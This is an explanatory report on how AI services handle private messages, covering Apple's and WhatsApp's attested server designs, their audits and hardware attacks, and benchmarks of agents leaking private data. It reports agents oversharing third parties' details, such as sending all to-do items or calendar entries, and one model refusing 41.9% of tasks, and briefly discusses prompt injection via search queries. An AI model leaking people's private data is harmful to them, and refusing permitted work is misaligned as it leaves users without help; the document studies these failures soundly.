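When a user attaches a screenshot to a regular chat, ChatGPT may save a second copy in Library or Space, its storage areas for files, and this copy can stay after the chat is gone. When Ben deletes a chat, he may see a checkbox for deleting its files too. If he doesn't, he has to find the screenshot and delete it himself. In the older Mac app, ChatGPT Classic, the upload can start before he presses send, so he may change his mind too late to stop it.

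A shorter retention period would also limit how many past chats a future order could reach. A company that takes 30 days to erase deleted chats may have a month of them when the order arrives, while one that keeps chats for only 72 hours, as Google did for Gemini users who had turned their history off, would have three days' worth. From then on, both would have to keep whatever the order covered.

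## Private Cloud Compute and WhatsApp Private Processing

The court could make OpenAI keep deleted chats because OpenAI still had them. Apple's Private Cloud Compute and WhatsApp's Private Processing, which is run by WhatsApp's parent company, Meta, use AI servers that are supposed to erase each request after answering it and keep the companies' staff from reading it in the meantime. If they work as described, these servers hold no old messages for a court to preserve or a thief to steal.

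### Why the server needs readable text

Phones can run small AI models, but the largest ones need data-centre hardware. In theory, homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on encrypted data without decrypting it. The security company Trail of Bits explained in *PCC* (2024) that this technique didn't yet scale to large language models, so Apple's servers needed access to unencrypted data.

On an ordinary cloud service, users have to trust the operator's promises. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, which introduced the system, points out that such promises can be broken without anyone intending harm. A new software version may record more than the last one, or an engineer investigating a fault may save thousands of requests, and outsiders normally have no way to find out.

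### One request through Apple's servers

Suppose Ben asks Siri AI on his iPhone whether he can drive Amira to the clinic on Thursday, and answering requires a larger model than the phone can run. The phone prepares a request containing his question, Amira's message and the choice of model.

The phone first has to find a machine to send the question and the message to. A relay run by another company hides the phone's internet address from Apple, and a single-use credential proves that the request is legitimate without identifying the user. Apple's load balancer, which distributes work among the machines, replies with a group of machines that are likely to be available. The load balancer never receives the question or the message.

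The phone then checks each machine's attestation. When a machine starts up, its security hardware computes a measurement, a short fingerprint of the software that changes if anyone alters the software. The machine signs the measurement with a key tied to its hardware. Apple also publishes the measurements of all approved software in a public log, from which it can't remove an entry without detection. In simplified form, the phone sends its data only if

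the hardware certificate is valid AND the measurement is in the public log

If both checks pass, the phone encrypts the request so that only the machines in that group can decrypt it. One of them decrypts the request, runs the model, returns the answer and deletes the question and Amira's message. Her message should therefore be readable on Apple's server only while the server handles the request.

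### Apple's five requirements

Apple's first requirement is stateless computation, which means a machine uses personal data only to answer the request and keeps none of it afterwards, even in logs. Because software can fail to delete data, each machine also encrypts its disk with a random key that it discards when it restarts, making anything left on the disk unreadable. The machines periodically recycle the memory that handled users' data, too.

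The second requirement is that technology, not just company policy, enforce the guarantees. Load balancers are a common weak point because engineers often inspect traffic there. Apple's load balancers don't have the keys to decrypt a request, so an engineer who carelessly saved traffic there would save only ciphertext.

Third, nobody at Apple may have special access to a running machine. Administrators of ordinary servers can log in remotely during an emergency, but Apple left out remote login and debugging tools, as well as general-purpose logging. Only logs and measurements that Apple has specified in advance can leave the machine, and they first go through several layers of review. This presumably makes faults harder to diagnose, a drawback most cloud companies have chosen to avoid.

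The fourth requirement, non-targetability, assumes that an attacker might break into a machine anyway. The attacker shouldn't be able to steer a particular person's requests to it. Because the load balancer doesn't know who is asking, it can't pick out Ben. Encrypting each request to a limited group of machines also restricts what a compromised one can read. If the phone chooses k of Apple's N machines, and each is equally likely to be in the group, then one compromised machine could decrypt

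share of requests = k / N

In a hypothetical case of 50 machines out of 10,000, the share is 0.5%. If Ben sent ten requests a day, the machine could decrypt about 18 of them a year, provided the attacker also obtained the encrypted traffic. So the design mainly protects people who are being targeted. A stranger's request, perhaps one that names Amira, could still reach a compromised machine by chance.

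The last requirement is verifiable transparency. Apple promised to publish the software image of every production version, along with tools for studying it and rewards for finding flaws. Apple may publish the image up to 90 days after the log entry, so a phone can send data to software that no outsider has examined yet. But the log entry stays, so a version that secretly recorded messages would leave lasting evidence, which deters such recording more than it prevents it.

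Private Cloud Compute would also make a court order like the one against OpenAI harder to carry out secretly. To begin recording requests, Apple would have to change the software on its servers, and iPhones should refuse to send requests to servers running the new version until Apple listed it publicly.

### Which servers answer Siri AI

Apple built Private Cloud Compute in 2024 on its own chips in its own data centres, and extended it to Google's data centres in June 2026. Apple's account of its models shows that the rebuilt Siri uses a model in Google Cloud for only some requests, although The Next Web described Siri as running on that model.

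| Model | Where it runs | Size or purpose |
|---|---|---|
| AFM 3 Core | On the device | 3 billion parameters |
| AFM 3 Core Advanced | On Apple's more powerful devices | 20 billion parameters, of which it uses 1 to 4 billion at a time |
| AFM 3 Cloud | On servers with Apple's chips | General server model |
| AFM 3 Cloud Pro | On NVIDIA chips in Google Cloud | Complex reasoning and tasks in which the AI uses tools |

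Ben's question about Thursday could go to any of these. 9to5Mac quotes Apple as saying it aims to match each request to the model that gives the best response with the least delay. That aim doesn't include keeping requests off Google's hardware. Siri AI is most useful when it acts across several apps, and those requests are the most likely to go to Google Cloud.

According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the same five requirements apply to the expanded system. Apple still controls the software, and its devices trust only versions it has approved. It records all the Google hardware in the system in a ledger that nobody can secretly rewrite. At least two independent suppliers must vouch for the software on any part that could leak user data if someone tampered with it, so one dishonest supplier shouldn't be able to deceive a phone alone.

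Apple gives up some control by running Private Cloud Compute on Google Cloud. It photographs the components of its own servers during manufacture and has an outside observer monitor the checks when the servers reach the data centre. On Google Cloud, it depends on processors from Intel, graphics chips from NVIDIA and a security chip from Google.

Apple also wrote in June that the Google servers would be "gradually ramping towards the complete set of protections" during the summer preview. That schedule implies that all the protections should have been ready when iOS 27 came out in September, but it doesn't confirm that they were. Sullivan (2026) similarly wrote in *Inside the new Siri AI and the privacy paradox of Apple Intelligence* that the arrangement's security would rest largely on Apple's word until the company opened it to inspection. Apple has promised to publish the software and let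 researchers test live machines, as it does for its own servers.

### How WhatsApp summarises Amira's message

Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) introduced a similar design. Meta faced a harder problem than Apple because WhatsApp had already promised that only the people in a conversation could read it.

Suppose Amira posts her news about the clinic in a WhatsApp group, and Ben returns to 40 unread messages and taps the button for a summary. His phone sends the text of the messages and the names their senders have chosen, but no photos, recordings or messages that have already disappeared. On Android it also sends the captions of pictures and videos. These details come from *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025), an audit of the summary service by the security company NCC Group.

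The phone checks the server's attestation much as an iPhone does, and two outside companies help guard against misconduct by Meta. Cloudflare maintains the log of approved software, and Fastly runs the relay that hides Ben's internet address. The phone also sends a fresh random number that the server must include in its attestation, so nobody can replay an old attestation. The phone rejects software that has expired or Meta has withdrawn.

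Inside the trusted execution environment, one AI model writes the summary and another checks that it meets Meta's standards. The second model could have been used to learn what people talk about. Meta's white paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, updated October 2026) says the system hides even the amount of traffic to such models, because that could reveal the results of their checks.

The servers have no database and don't keep the working data that a language model builds up while processing a text, so Ben's phone has to send the whole conversation again with each new question. If Amira's message is in the first of ten questions, the servers receive it ten times and are supposed to delete it each time.

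Only Ben decides whether to ask for a summary. But Meta says users must be able to use a setting called Advanced Chat Privacy to keep messages out of AI features. This could give Amira some say, which she didn't have over ChatGPT's plugin for Apple Messages.

### What leaves the protected machines

Both companies need some information from their servers to keep them running. Meta's protected machines keep a full log internally and export only lines that match an approved list. They also export error reports, with sensitive parts removed, and figures such as processor load. Phones check a measurement of the software, which includes the log-filtering rules, so Meta can't loosen the rules without changing that measurement. The staff who write the rules could still approve a type of line that turns out to contain part of someone's message, and Meta lists accidental logging among the threats it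 considered.

Web searches are a deliberate exception. If Ben asks WhatsApp's AI something that requires recent information, the model sends a search query in plaintext to Meta, which forwards it to a search company. One question can produce up to five queries of up to 100 characters each, and "The clinic has a slot on Thursday" takes only 33. Meta doesn't attach the user's identity to queries, has designed the model to include as little as possible in them, and lets users see each search or turn the feature off. But a query's content can still identify someone, and Amira won't see the query.

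The white paper on Private Processing isn't quite consistent about prompt injection. In its list of threats, it argues that prompt injection can't expose data to outsiders because features built on Private Processing share nothing with anyone else. But in its chapter on web search, it says that the system limits the number of queries partly to reduce the risk of prompt injection. The second passage is more convincing, since a search query can carry data out of the system.

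| | Apple's Private Cloud Compute, on Apple's chips | WhatsApp's Private Processing |
|---|---|---|
| What the company should be unable to read | The request and the answer | The same, apart from web searches |
| What it can log | Logs and measurements specified in advance | Approved log lines, filtered error reports and usage figures |
| Does a relay hide the user's internet address? | Yes | While the system chooses a machine, but some features then connect directly |
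| What outsiders can inspect | Software images of every production version and some source code | Software, for eligible researchers, but not the AI models or their standing instructions |

### What the auditors found

NCC Group spent 115 working days on the summary service in the first half of 2025, mostly reading its source code. The auditors confirmed that the servers didn't keep user data after processing. They also reported 21 problems. Meta fixed 16 of them, and the other five were low-risk or lower.

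One serious problem was that the protected machine accepted unnecessary network connections, through which private data could have escaped. Another was that it could have kept using old software with known flaws indefinitely. The auditors also found that Meta supplied the keys used to hide who sent each request, which could have let Meta single out users. Meta addressed all three problems.

A separate audit before the launch found 28 problems, eight of them severe. In *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), Trail of Bits reported that Meta had fully resolved 16 and partly resolved four. Meta chose not to fix the remaining eight, which were minor.

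In one case, the machine loaded some of its settings after the hardware had taken the measurement. A malicious insider at Meta could have used those settings to run extra code that copied every message, and the attestation would still have been valid. In another, someone who broke into a machine once could have reused its attestation to impersonate it indefinitely. Meta now restricts the settings, and the random number from the phone prevents attestations from being reused.

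The phone would have trusted the machine in both cases, which show two limits of attestation. A measurement can leave out something that affects how the machine behaves, as it did with the settings, or it can correctly identify software that has a flaw, such as the needless network connections.

Trail of Bits still concluded that this approach can protect private data if engineers get the details right, but it expected other companies to make similar mistakes. That warning is relevant to Apple's servers at Google, which use comparable technology. Trail of Bits had called Apple's original design "exceptional" in 2024, but it based that judgement on the published design, not on an audit of running machines.

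NCC Group audited one feature as it existed in early 2025, and Meta has revised its white paper twice since then, so the audit may not reflect the current version. NCC Group wrote that users still have to trust Meta not to hide malicious behaviour in closed-source software, not to collude with Cloudflare or Fastly, and to guard its signing keys.

### Attacks on the hardware

The arrangement depends on the chip that signs the measurement. Trail of Bits noted in April 2026 that researchers had recently published physical attacks on the protection built into AMD and Intel processors. WhatsApp uses AMD's version, and Apple uses Intel's on Google Cloud.

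AMD's protection doesn't fully cover advanced physical attacks, according to Trail of Bits. Meta notes that AMD also excludes some attacks that infer secrets from patterns in how a processor uses its memory. These attacks could expose data without AMD breaking any promise, so the company that runs the data centre has to provide the missing protection.

Meta restricts which processors it trusts and publishes their identities in the outside log, so that a compromised chip elsewhere can't pass for one of its own. The NVIDIA graphics chips that Meta uses are a weaker point because they don't encrypt their own memory or their links to other graphics chips. Meta relies partly on the links being very fast and on nobody selling equipment to tap them, which could change. Meta says it will consider switching Private Processing off if it learns of a weakness that it can't fix soon.

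These attacks require skill, time and physical access to the data centre. A burglar or an ordinary infostealer couldn't carry them out, but an insider working for a government might. NCC Group considered them improbable as long as phones accept only Meta's own machines, though it wrote that the AMD and NVIDIA technologies have "imperfect track records". The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, says the technology has vulnerabilities and lacks security certifications, but is a valuable extra layer of defence.

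### Google's plan to remember

Google's equivalent, Private AI Compute, also runs AI models in isolated hardware that Google says it can't see into. Until now, it has erased everything at the end of each task. In September 2026, Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* announced that the system would start keeping information between tasks.

*Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (Pogorelec, 2026) explains that Google will store each user's information in encrypted form, and only the user's devices will hold the keys. When the AI needs the information, a device will connect to the protected server, which will decrypt the information, answer the request, save anything new and encrypt it all again. Google has published a technical description, a record of its server software and the results of an independent audit.

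The plan would let an assistant continue a conversation on another device. It would also put a derived copy of Amira's message on a server, possibly long after the original disappeared. If the encryption works, a court could order Google to preserve that copy, but Google couldn't read it. Ben's phone could still unlock the copy, so anyone who controlled the phone could read it.

### Who decides how much privacy to promise

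The events of 2026 support Whittaker's objection that such systems still leave the provider to decide how much privacy to guarantee. Google decided that its servers would start retaining data, Apple decided to use another company's data centres, and Meta lets searches leave the protected area in plaintext. All three companies disclosed these decisions. Attestation can expose a secret change to the software, but it can't stop a company from openly weakening its guarantee. Ben can respond by turning the feature off, but Amira has to rely on him to read the announcement and do so.

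Still, these systems do more than Whittaker's remark suggests. With ordinary servers, Ben can't tell whether the operator follows its own rules. Apple's and WhatsApp's designs are also serious attempts to meet Knodel and colleagues' condition about third parties in remote processing, which ChatGPT's Messages plugin failed. For people who want no AI processing, an exclusion that Signal could set for its own app would be better. For those who do want it, a server that has to prove what software it is running is much better than one with only a privacy policy.

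### What stays on the phone

When a server keeps no records, the phone often has to store more. WhatsApp's AI can continue a conversation only because the user's phone stores the history and sends it again. Apple says Siri AI draws on Spotlight's search index, which exists whether or not a request goes to a server. The answer also arrives on the phone, where the user can save it.

If Apple's server deletes Amira's message after ten seconds but Ben keeps the answer in a note, her appointment stays on record as long as the note exists. Deleting the message from the server is still worthwhile because fewer people could get at it.

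WhatsApp's reports can create another copy of the messages. Users who want to verify what Private Processing did can turn on these reports, which are off by default. Ben's phone can then produce a file with the attestation details, the messages it sent and the AI's response. WhatsApp removes messages that are no longer available when he generates the report, but the white paper doesn't say whether it also removes a summary that mentions them. A report he has already exported stays wherever he saved it, so checking that Meta kept nothing may leave Ben with a permanent record of Amira's appointment.

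### Doing all the work on the device

If a model on Ben's phone answers his question, Amira's message doesn't have to leave the phone, and neither of them has to trust a data centre. Apple itself says local processing has clear advantages. Users control their own devices, and because there is no central store, someone who wanted a million people's messages would have to attack a million phones.

Local processing doesn't prevent lasting copies, as Recall's months of screenshots show. The safest arrangement would be a local model that keeps its records only briefly.

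Local models are also much smaller than server models. According to a Bloomberg report that Sullivan cites, the model behind Apple's most capable server version has about 1.2 trillion parameters, 60 times as many as the largest model Apple runs on a device. A small model may be enough to find the day of an appointment, but not to rearrange the week's other plans around it.

The gain from moving between servers seems more modest. In Apple's tests with human graders, overall satisfaction with text answers was roughly 10% higher for the model on Google Cloud than for the model on Apple's own chips. The improvement may be larger for the complicated tasks that Apple built the Google Cloud model for. But for everyday questions about other people's messages, many users might prefer a slightly worse answer that involves fewer companies' machines, and Apple could let them choose.

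## Whether models can recognise and withhold private data

Even if every server erased Amira's message after using it, Ben's agent could still mention her appointment in an email to his boss. The AI model might prevent this by recognising that the appointment is private and leaving it out. Two experiments from 2026 tested this ability. The first measured how well models find private information on a screen, so that software could cover it before a remote model sees the screen. The second measured whether agents share only information appropriate for the recipient.

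### Finding private information on a screen

In *GUIGuard-Bench*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 4,080 screenshots of AI agents carrying out 241 tasks, such as checking Gmail or texting a contact, on simulated Android phones and Linux computers. An AI model proposed privacy labels, which human annotators corrected. Each label marks a region of the screen and records what kind of information it contains, how risky it would be to expose that information and whether the agent needs it for the task. For example, an agent asked to reply to Amira needs her name but not the bank notification above it.

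The researchers then asked eight models to find the private items. A model had to reproduce nearly all of an item's text and draw a box around it that roughly matched the annotators' box:

area inside both boxes / area inside either box ≥ 0.6

| Average for the eight models | Android | PC |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly judged whether a screenshot contained anything private | 89.0% | 63.3% |
| Share of private items found | 52.9% | 13.5% |
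| Share found and labelled correctly in every respect | 8.8% | 0.6% |

The models often detected that a screen contained something private but couldn't identify exactly where or what it was. They did worse on computers, where screens hold more text and several private items can overlap.

The matching rule is rather strict for measuring how well a model could hide private data. If a model draws a box twice as large as necessary, the overlap is only 0.5 and the item counts as missed, although covering that box would hide the item completely. A tool that draws larger boxes could therefore hide more private data than the table implies, but it would also hide more of what the agent needs.

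Health information seems especially hard to find. Qwen3.5, a large open-weight model, found 11.1% of identity details but only 5.1% of the items in the category that includes health and religion. Amira's message falls in that category, and Recall's filter would probably miss it too.

The detector would have to run on Ben's device, because sending the screenshot elsewhere for checking would disclose the data it is meant to protect. Wang and colleagues used all eight models through online services. A model small enough to run on Ben's laptop would probably find less private data.

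### Covering it before a remote model looks

Wang and colleagues tested four ways to hide a private item once software has found it: black rectangles, a mosaic that blurs the region, random blocks that cover parts of it, and replacement text of the same kind and length, such as "Nadia" for "Amira".

To test hiding private data separately from finding it, they covered the regions that the human annotators had marked and asked two models to read any private information that remained. With black rectangles, 93.4% of the items were safe from Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 94.0% for the mosaic, 88.2% for random blocks and 81.2% for replacement text. Black rectangles hide text completely, so the 6.6% of items that were still exposed came mainly from text that the annotators had missed.

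In practice, a model has to find the items first, so

share protected = share found × share that stays hidden

With black rectangles, the estimate is about 49% on Android (52.9% × 93.4%) and 13% on a PC. The harsh matching rule makes these figures rough, but they show that better detection would help far more than better masking.

Hiding information can also confuse the agent. To measure this, the researchers had each model plan every step of a task twice, once from the original screenshots and once from the altered ones. GPT-5 then scored how well the two plans agreed, from 0 to 4, and the researchers treated an average of 3 as acceptable. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest, at 2.83, and three small models built specifically for operating screens scored between 0.55 and 1.78.

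This test measures planning fidelity offline, not task success. Whatever a model planned, it received the next screenshot from the original agent's recorded run, so a different plan might have worked just as well and an identical one might have failed at the final step. Replacement text had the lowest average score, 1.79, but the test method may partly explain this. A plan to message "Nadia" names a different person from a plan to message "Amira", even though software on Ben's laptop could change the name back.

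Two smaller tests were closer to real use. Claude Sonnet 4.6 clicked the right place on 96.5% of unaltered Android screens, but on 70.6% after black rectangles covered the private items. Software on the device has access to the original screen, so leaving the clicking to it would avoid much of this loss. In a live test on Android, hiding only high-risk information reduced task success moderately, and hiding medium- and low-risk information as well reduced it substantially.

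*MINIM* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar filter that runs on the user's device. It keeps the parts of a screen that the task requires, makes some sensitive details vaguer and removes the rest, which can include authentication codes and private notifications. The filter relies on a model's judgement of what is relevant, so it can make mistakes. But the remote model can't reveal a code that the filter has removed, however badly that model behaves.

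### What contextual integrity requires

Redaction can't solve the problem when an agent needs private information for its task and has to decide how much to pass on. Researchers usually approach this through contextual integrity, a theory that Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. It holds that information should be passed on only in ways that the setting where it was originally shared allows. This depends on the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information and the terms on which it was shared. For example, Amira can tell Ben about her appointment because he is driving her there, but Ben shouldn't tell his boss.

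*Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) turned this idea into AgentCIBench, a set of 117 scenarios in a mock workspace with six apps that test for three kinds of failure. Suppose Ben asks his agent to tell his boss when he is free on Thursday, and his calendar has "Drive Amira to the clinic" at ten.

| Failure | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Visual co-location | It copies the entry about Amira because it is next to the free slot |
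| Task-ambiguity overshare | Ben says only "update my boss about Thursday", and it sends his plans for the whole day |
| Recipient misalignment | It sends his boss details that would have been fine to send to Amira's sister |

Each scenario specifies what the agent's output must include and what it must not. A run counts as a leak if the output contains a forbidden item. An agent could get a low leak rate simply by refusing to do anything, so Goel and Gurevych mainly use

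leakage when engaged = leaking runs / runs in which the agent attempts the task

GPT-5.4 leaked private data in only 18.8% of all scenarios, partly because it refused 41.9% of them. It leaked in 32.4% of the scenarios it attempted.

### How 15 agents performed

The reported average leakage across the 15 agents was 67.9%. Twelve of them leaked in more than half the scenarios, according to the paper's table of results for each agent and its conclusion. Some accounts of the paper say 11 because its abstract gives that figure incorrectly.

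An agent could be good at the tasks and still often leak private data. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 96.6% of the tasks, more than any other agent, but leaked in 98.3% of the scenarios it attempted. Claude Opus 4.7 leaked in 14.0% and still completed more than three-quarters of the tasks. Its weak spot was private information next to what it was looking for, which it leaked in a third of the relevant scenarios.

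These rates don't measure how often agents leak in everyday use, because an automated search selected difficult scenarios, and the people and messages in them were invented. The comparisons between agents are more informative than the rates.

In the main test, the agents received the apps' contents as structured data. Goel and Gurevych also had Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 operate the apps themselves in 50 scenarios. Many runs reached the 20-step limit before the agent had written anything. Among the runs that produced something, Opus leaked in 6 of 14 and Sonnet in 8 of 10. Opus's rate of 43% is three times its rate in the main test, but with only 14 runs, the true rate could plausibly be from about 18% to 71%.

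In one of these runs, the user asked the agent to check their to-do list and send Nora a quick message "with the remaining". Nobody had ticked anything off, so Opus sent Nora all 12 items, including ones about a plumber, a vet and a dry cleaner. The benchmark counts this as a leak because Nora had only wanted a status update. Although Opus did what the user literally asked, a human assistant would probably have left out the vet, or at least asked first.

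Sonnet leaked at about the same rate with only the text of the interface as it did with screenshots, so screenshots were not the main cause of the leaks. Switching from screenshots to the accessibility interface, as OpenAI did with Computer History, is therefore unlikely to make an agent leak less.

### Telling the agent to be careful

Goel and Gurevych tried three instructions on three of the models. The first told the agent to read only the fields it needed. The second gave it four questions to consider, such as whether the information was necessary and suited the recipient. The third required it to name the recipient and what would be appropriate for that person before writing anything. Leakage when engaged fell from an average of 51.7% to between 15.8% and 19.0%, and the agents completed more tasks.

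They also tested a separate model that removed private details from each finished draft. It cut leakage across all runs from 37.7% to 10.2%, slightly more than the instructions did. However, the share of successful tasks fell from 63.3% to 22.5%, because the filter had no information about the task and deleted details that the recipient needed.

Other researchers have had less success with instructions. *LLMs and Contextual Integrity* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes results from CIMemories, a benchmark for assistants with long-term memory, in which models told to protect privacy shared everything or nothing. GPT-5's privacy violations rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40, and to 25.1% when it ran the same prompts five times.

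The difference may be that some instructions give the model a procedure, while others only urge it to be discreet. Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI* describes PrivacyChecker, which makes a model list each flow of information and decide whether to allow it. This reduced GPT-4o's leakage from 33.1% to 8.3% on PrivacyLens, a standard test. Leakage fell less with OpenAI's o3 in a live setting with three tools, from 28.6% with a prompt that simply asked for "the highest level of discretion" to 16.7% with PrivacyChecker.

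### Training a model to withhold

Training changes the model itself, so unlike an instruction, it doesn't have to be repeated every time. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. Lan, Inan and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, used this method to teach models to reason about what to disclose. They raised the score when a model included details the task required and lowered it when the model included details the task didn't require. The training needed only about 700 invented examples, according to Lan's dissertation, *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026).

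| Model | Leakage before and after training | Helpfulness before and after, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 47.9% → 31.1% | 1.78 → 1.84 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.3% → 33.7% | 1.99 → 2.08 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 52.9% → 33.9% | 2.37 → 2.30 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.2% → 18.5% | 1.05 → 1.18 |

Three of the models leaked about a third less often and remained about as helpful. Llama didn't improve, but it was already the least helpful model, so it may have leaked little because its responses contained little information. Merely prompting the models to reason about privacy reduced helpfulness more in some cases, with Mistral's score falling to 1.17.

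The scoring looked for particular words, so a model could avoid the penalty by rephrasing a secret. In *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) based their scores on human judgement instead. They showed 599 people pairs of responses by AI agents and asked which response was better, whether either leaked private information and whether either left out something important. During training, a frozen copy of the model used this feedback to judge new responses to the same prompts.

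The clearest measure is the share of "clean" responses, which neither leak nor omit anything important.

| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | Leaks | Omits something important | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 56.1% | 53.4% | 19.1% |
| With Lan and colleagues' word-based scoring | 38.3% | 61.5% | 21.9% |
| With scoring based on human comments | 28.6% | 51.2% | 32.6% |

Training with word-based scoring mostly made this model say less. Training with human comments halved its leaks without making it omit more, but two-thirds of its responses were still flawed. Larger models did better without this training. When the prompt mentioned privacy, GPT-5.5 gave clean responses 70.7% of the time, though it still leaked in 14.5% of cases. Two annotators agreed only 78% of the time on whether a response leaked, so no model could score perfectly by everyone's standards.

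### Secrets that an observer can work out

An agent can also reveal a secret without stating it directly. *Indistinguishable Agents* (He, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose user had told it about a spouse's gender transition. The agent then told a shop's AI assistant that the customer "is going through a personal transition". A test for direct disclosure found nothing wrong.

Their solution is to train the agent on pairs of situations that differ only in the private facts. In one pair, the user wants cheap gardening gloves in both cases, but in one case their pension fund has collapsed and in the other they have a small side business. Another model sees everything the shop sees and guesses which case it is. If it guesses correctly with probability p, its advantage is

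advantage = |2p − 1|

This measure is 0 for pure guessing and 1 for certainty. During training, the agent's score is its success at the task minus a penalty that grows with the evidence it reveals.

On a difficult set of simulated shopping tasks, this training reduced the observer's advantage from 0.81 to 0.03, so correct guesses fell from about 90% to 52%. The agent also completed 83.8% of the tasks, up from 58.6%, because the training taught it to shop as well. Training for shopping alone raised completion to 87.7%, so including privacy lowered it by about four percentage points. The method worked less well for writing messages, where the advantage fell from 0.59 to 0.19. Each result comes from a single training run, and the shop's assistant always asked a scripted question, whereas a real one could ask follow-up questions.

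When He and colleagues trained the agent only to complete its tasks, the observer's advantage rose to 0.91. *MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) found that training online research agents for success alone also made them leak more, and that adding a score for privacy reversed this. Developers therefore can't assume that agents will leak less as they become more capable.

### Deciding what to remember

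An agent that never tells anyone about Amira's appointment might still save it in its own memory. One way to prevent this is to train the agent not to look at secrets unnecessarily, because it can't save what it hasn't read. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) does this for agents that type commands, rewarding them for completing their task and subtracting points for needless access to secrets. A separate program also checks each action before it runs.

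Other designs let the agent save the information but restrict its later use. The system in *What to Remember, What to Reveal* (2026) stores sensitive values separately from the rest of a memory and releases them only with authorisation. *HEAMS* (2026) tested a model that checks each memory before the agent receives it and withholds sensitive details unless the task clearly needs them. This cut the share of tasks with a leak from 57.6% to 31.8% but made the agent somewhat less helpful. In both designs the secret remains in storage, where malware or a court order could still expose it.

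When an agent saves a fact, it may also have no way to tell that the fact is sensitive. Suppose Ben mentions in March that he drives Amira to Mill Street every Thursday, and in June that the cancer clinic has moved to Mill Street. Neither fact is secret by itself, but together they suggest that Amira has cancer. Even a perfectly trained agent could not have known in March to leave out the first fact. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) contains 288 test cases of this kind, in which no single conversation reveals the secret.

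Users can't always correct such mistakes afterwards. *FORGETMENOT* (2026), an audit of commercial agents, warns that these agents can store more about people than users can see. It recommends telling users when an agent saves something and requiring consent for the most sensitive kinds of information.

### Copies that exist before the model decides

Training can change only what the model produces, while the software around the model takes the screenshots and controls what gets recorded. If that software logs a screenshot showing Amira's message, the message is in the log even if the model never mentions it. Recall and Computer History also capture the screen before any assistant answers a question about it.

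*MemPrivacy* (2026) describes a memory system, Memobase, that first writes conversations to a temporary store and later turns them into memories. Training a model to leave secrets out of the memories would not keep them out of the temporary store.

A model could delete a log if the software gave it a tool to do so, but that tool wouldn't normally reach backups or the AI company's servers. *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agent memory, found that nobody has yet certified the erasure of original data and derived copies in long-running agents.

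Reasoning about what to withhold can create another copy of the private data. PrivacyChecker makes the model write down which details it should withhold. If the model writes "do not mention Amira's clinic appointment" and the software logs its reasoning, as Claude Cowork did in March, the log now contains another sentence about the appointment. Even if the email to Ben's boss doesn't mention the appointment, that sentence stays in the log unless a filter recognises it as private and redacts it.

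### When the model becomes a copy

If a company trains a model on its users' conversations, the model can become a copy too. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text. After each attempt, training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next piece more likely. This mostly teaches the model general patterns, but sometimes the model learns a passage well enough to repeat it. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues demonstrated this in 2021 by extracting pieces of training text from a language model.

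One ordinary sentence about a clinic, among billions of conversations, will probably not be recoverable from a trained model. But repetition makes memorisation more likely, and an agent's record of one task can contain dozens of copies of the same password. Unless a company removed duplicates and secrets from such records before training on them, the training data would include every copy.

Deleting the conversation afterwards doesn't undo the training. The company can leave the conversation out of the next model's training, but can't delete it from the current model as it would delete a file. The survey of agent memory lists removing data from a model's parameters among the things that nobody has certified. Amira's message would then remain exposed for as long as anyone used the model, which could be indefinitely if the company has released it for download.

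Companies can teach models discretion without using real conversations. Lan and colleagues used invented examples, as did Tamber and colleagues, who point out that collecting and sharing real ones would itself violate people's privacy. Wang and colleagues collected some real private screenshots, with consent, and keep about half of their benchmark unpublished. They will test an outside model on that half only if its operator agrees not to keep the screenshots or train on them, and they advise against running the test if the operator can't adequately guarantee this.

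### What to leave to the model's judgement

A model's judgement is most useful where the right answer depends on the situation and somebody can check it. One example is deciding what to tell Ben's boss about Thursday. No fixed rule could decide this well, and the filter that didn't understand the task made the agents nearly useless. A model can suggest "I'm out until noon", and Ben can read the message before it's sent.

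Judgement is a poor safeguard where one mistake is enough to cause lasting harm. If an agent has a 1% chance of exposing a password in each task, and the tasks are independent, the chance that it does so at least once in 100 tasks is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The 1% leak rate is hypothetical, but it is far lower than any rate measured in AgentCIBench. If a password manager fills in the password outside the model's view, the model can't expose it.

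| Decision | Who or what should make it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| What to tell Ben's boss about Thursday | The model, with Ben's approval | It depends on the recipient and the purpose |
| Whether the model receives a password or session token | Software outside the model | The model doesn't need the secret itself |
| Which apps the agent may read | The operating system | A model has to read a message before it can judge whether it should have |
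| How long logs and memories last | Software that deletes them on schedule | Deletion also covers secrets that nobody recognised |
| Whether conversations can train a model | The company, before training starts | Nobody can reliably remove them afterwards |

Scheduled deletion matters most for Amira, because the models that Wang and colleagues tested would often have failed to recognise that her message was private. If Ben's software erases its logs and memories after a day, it also erases the record of her appointment, whether or not a model recognised it as private.
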